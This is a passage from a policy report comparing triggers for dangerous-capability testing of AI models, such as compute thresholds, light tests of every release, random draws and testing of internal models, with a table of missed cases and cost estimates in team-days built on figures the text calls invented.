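| Either trigger is enough | 5.8 | 9.4 | 15.2 |

The "both" design, which uses compute as a first filter and capability as a second, saves a lot of work but misses more than a third of the dangerous models, and would have missed DeepSeek-R1. The "either" design catches slightly more of the dangerous models than section 5's loose screen, with about four fewer tests. In practice its advantage would be smaller, because compute and capability are related and tend to miss the same models. Reach would add more because it is less closely related to capability, as long as it sends popular but ordinary models to tests for bias and manipulation instead of tests for weapons risks.

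On section 5's figures, a light minimum test for every release would cost only about as much as one full test a year. A compute filter would then no longer determine which released models testers look at, but it would still be useful for warning them before release that a large model is coming.

None of these combinations covers everything, as the cases in this section show:

| Case | Compute threshold at release | Light test of every release | 10% random draw | Trigger during training or internal use |
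|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | No, never released | No | No | Yes, if it covers evaluation runs |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | No, unreleased at the time | No | No | Yes, if the tests are long enough |
| Evo 2 | No | Only with a biology test | One chance in ten, if specialised models are eligible | Only with a biology test |
| GPT-4 Turbo with better software | Tests would come too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |
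| Grok's changed instructions | No | Only if new instructions count as a release | Unlikely | No |

Using the same invented figures, covering most of these gaps would take 3,520 team-days a year, or about 14 teams, slightly more than the 13 that section 5 estimated for a full test of every release. Light tests of 40 releases would take 80 team-days, full tests of ten flagged models 800, and full tests of three randomly chosen models 240. Re-testing ten models twice a year would add 1,600, and testing the strongest internal model at each of five companies twice a year would add 800. About two-thirds of the work would go to models that were already on the market or had never reached it.
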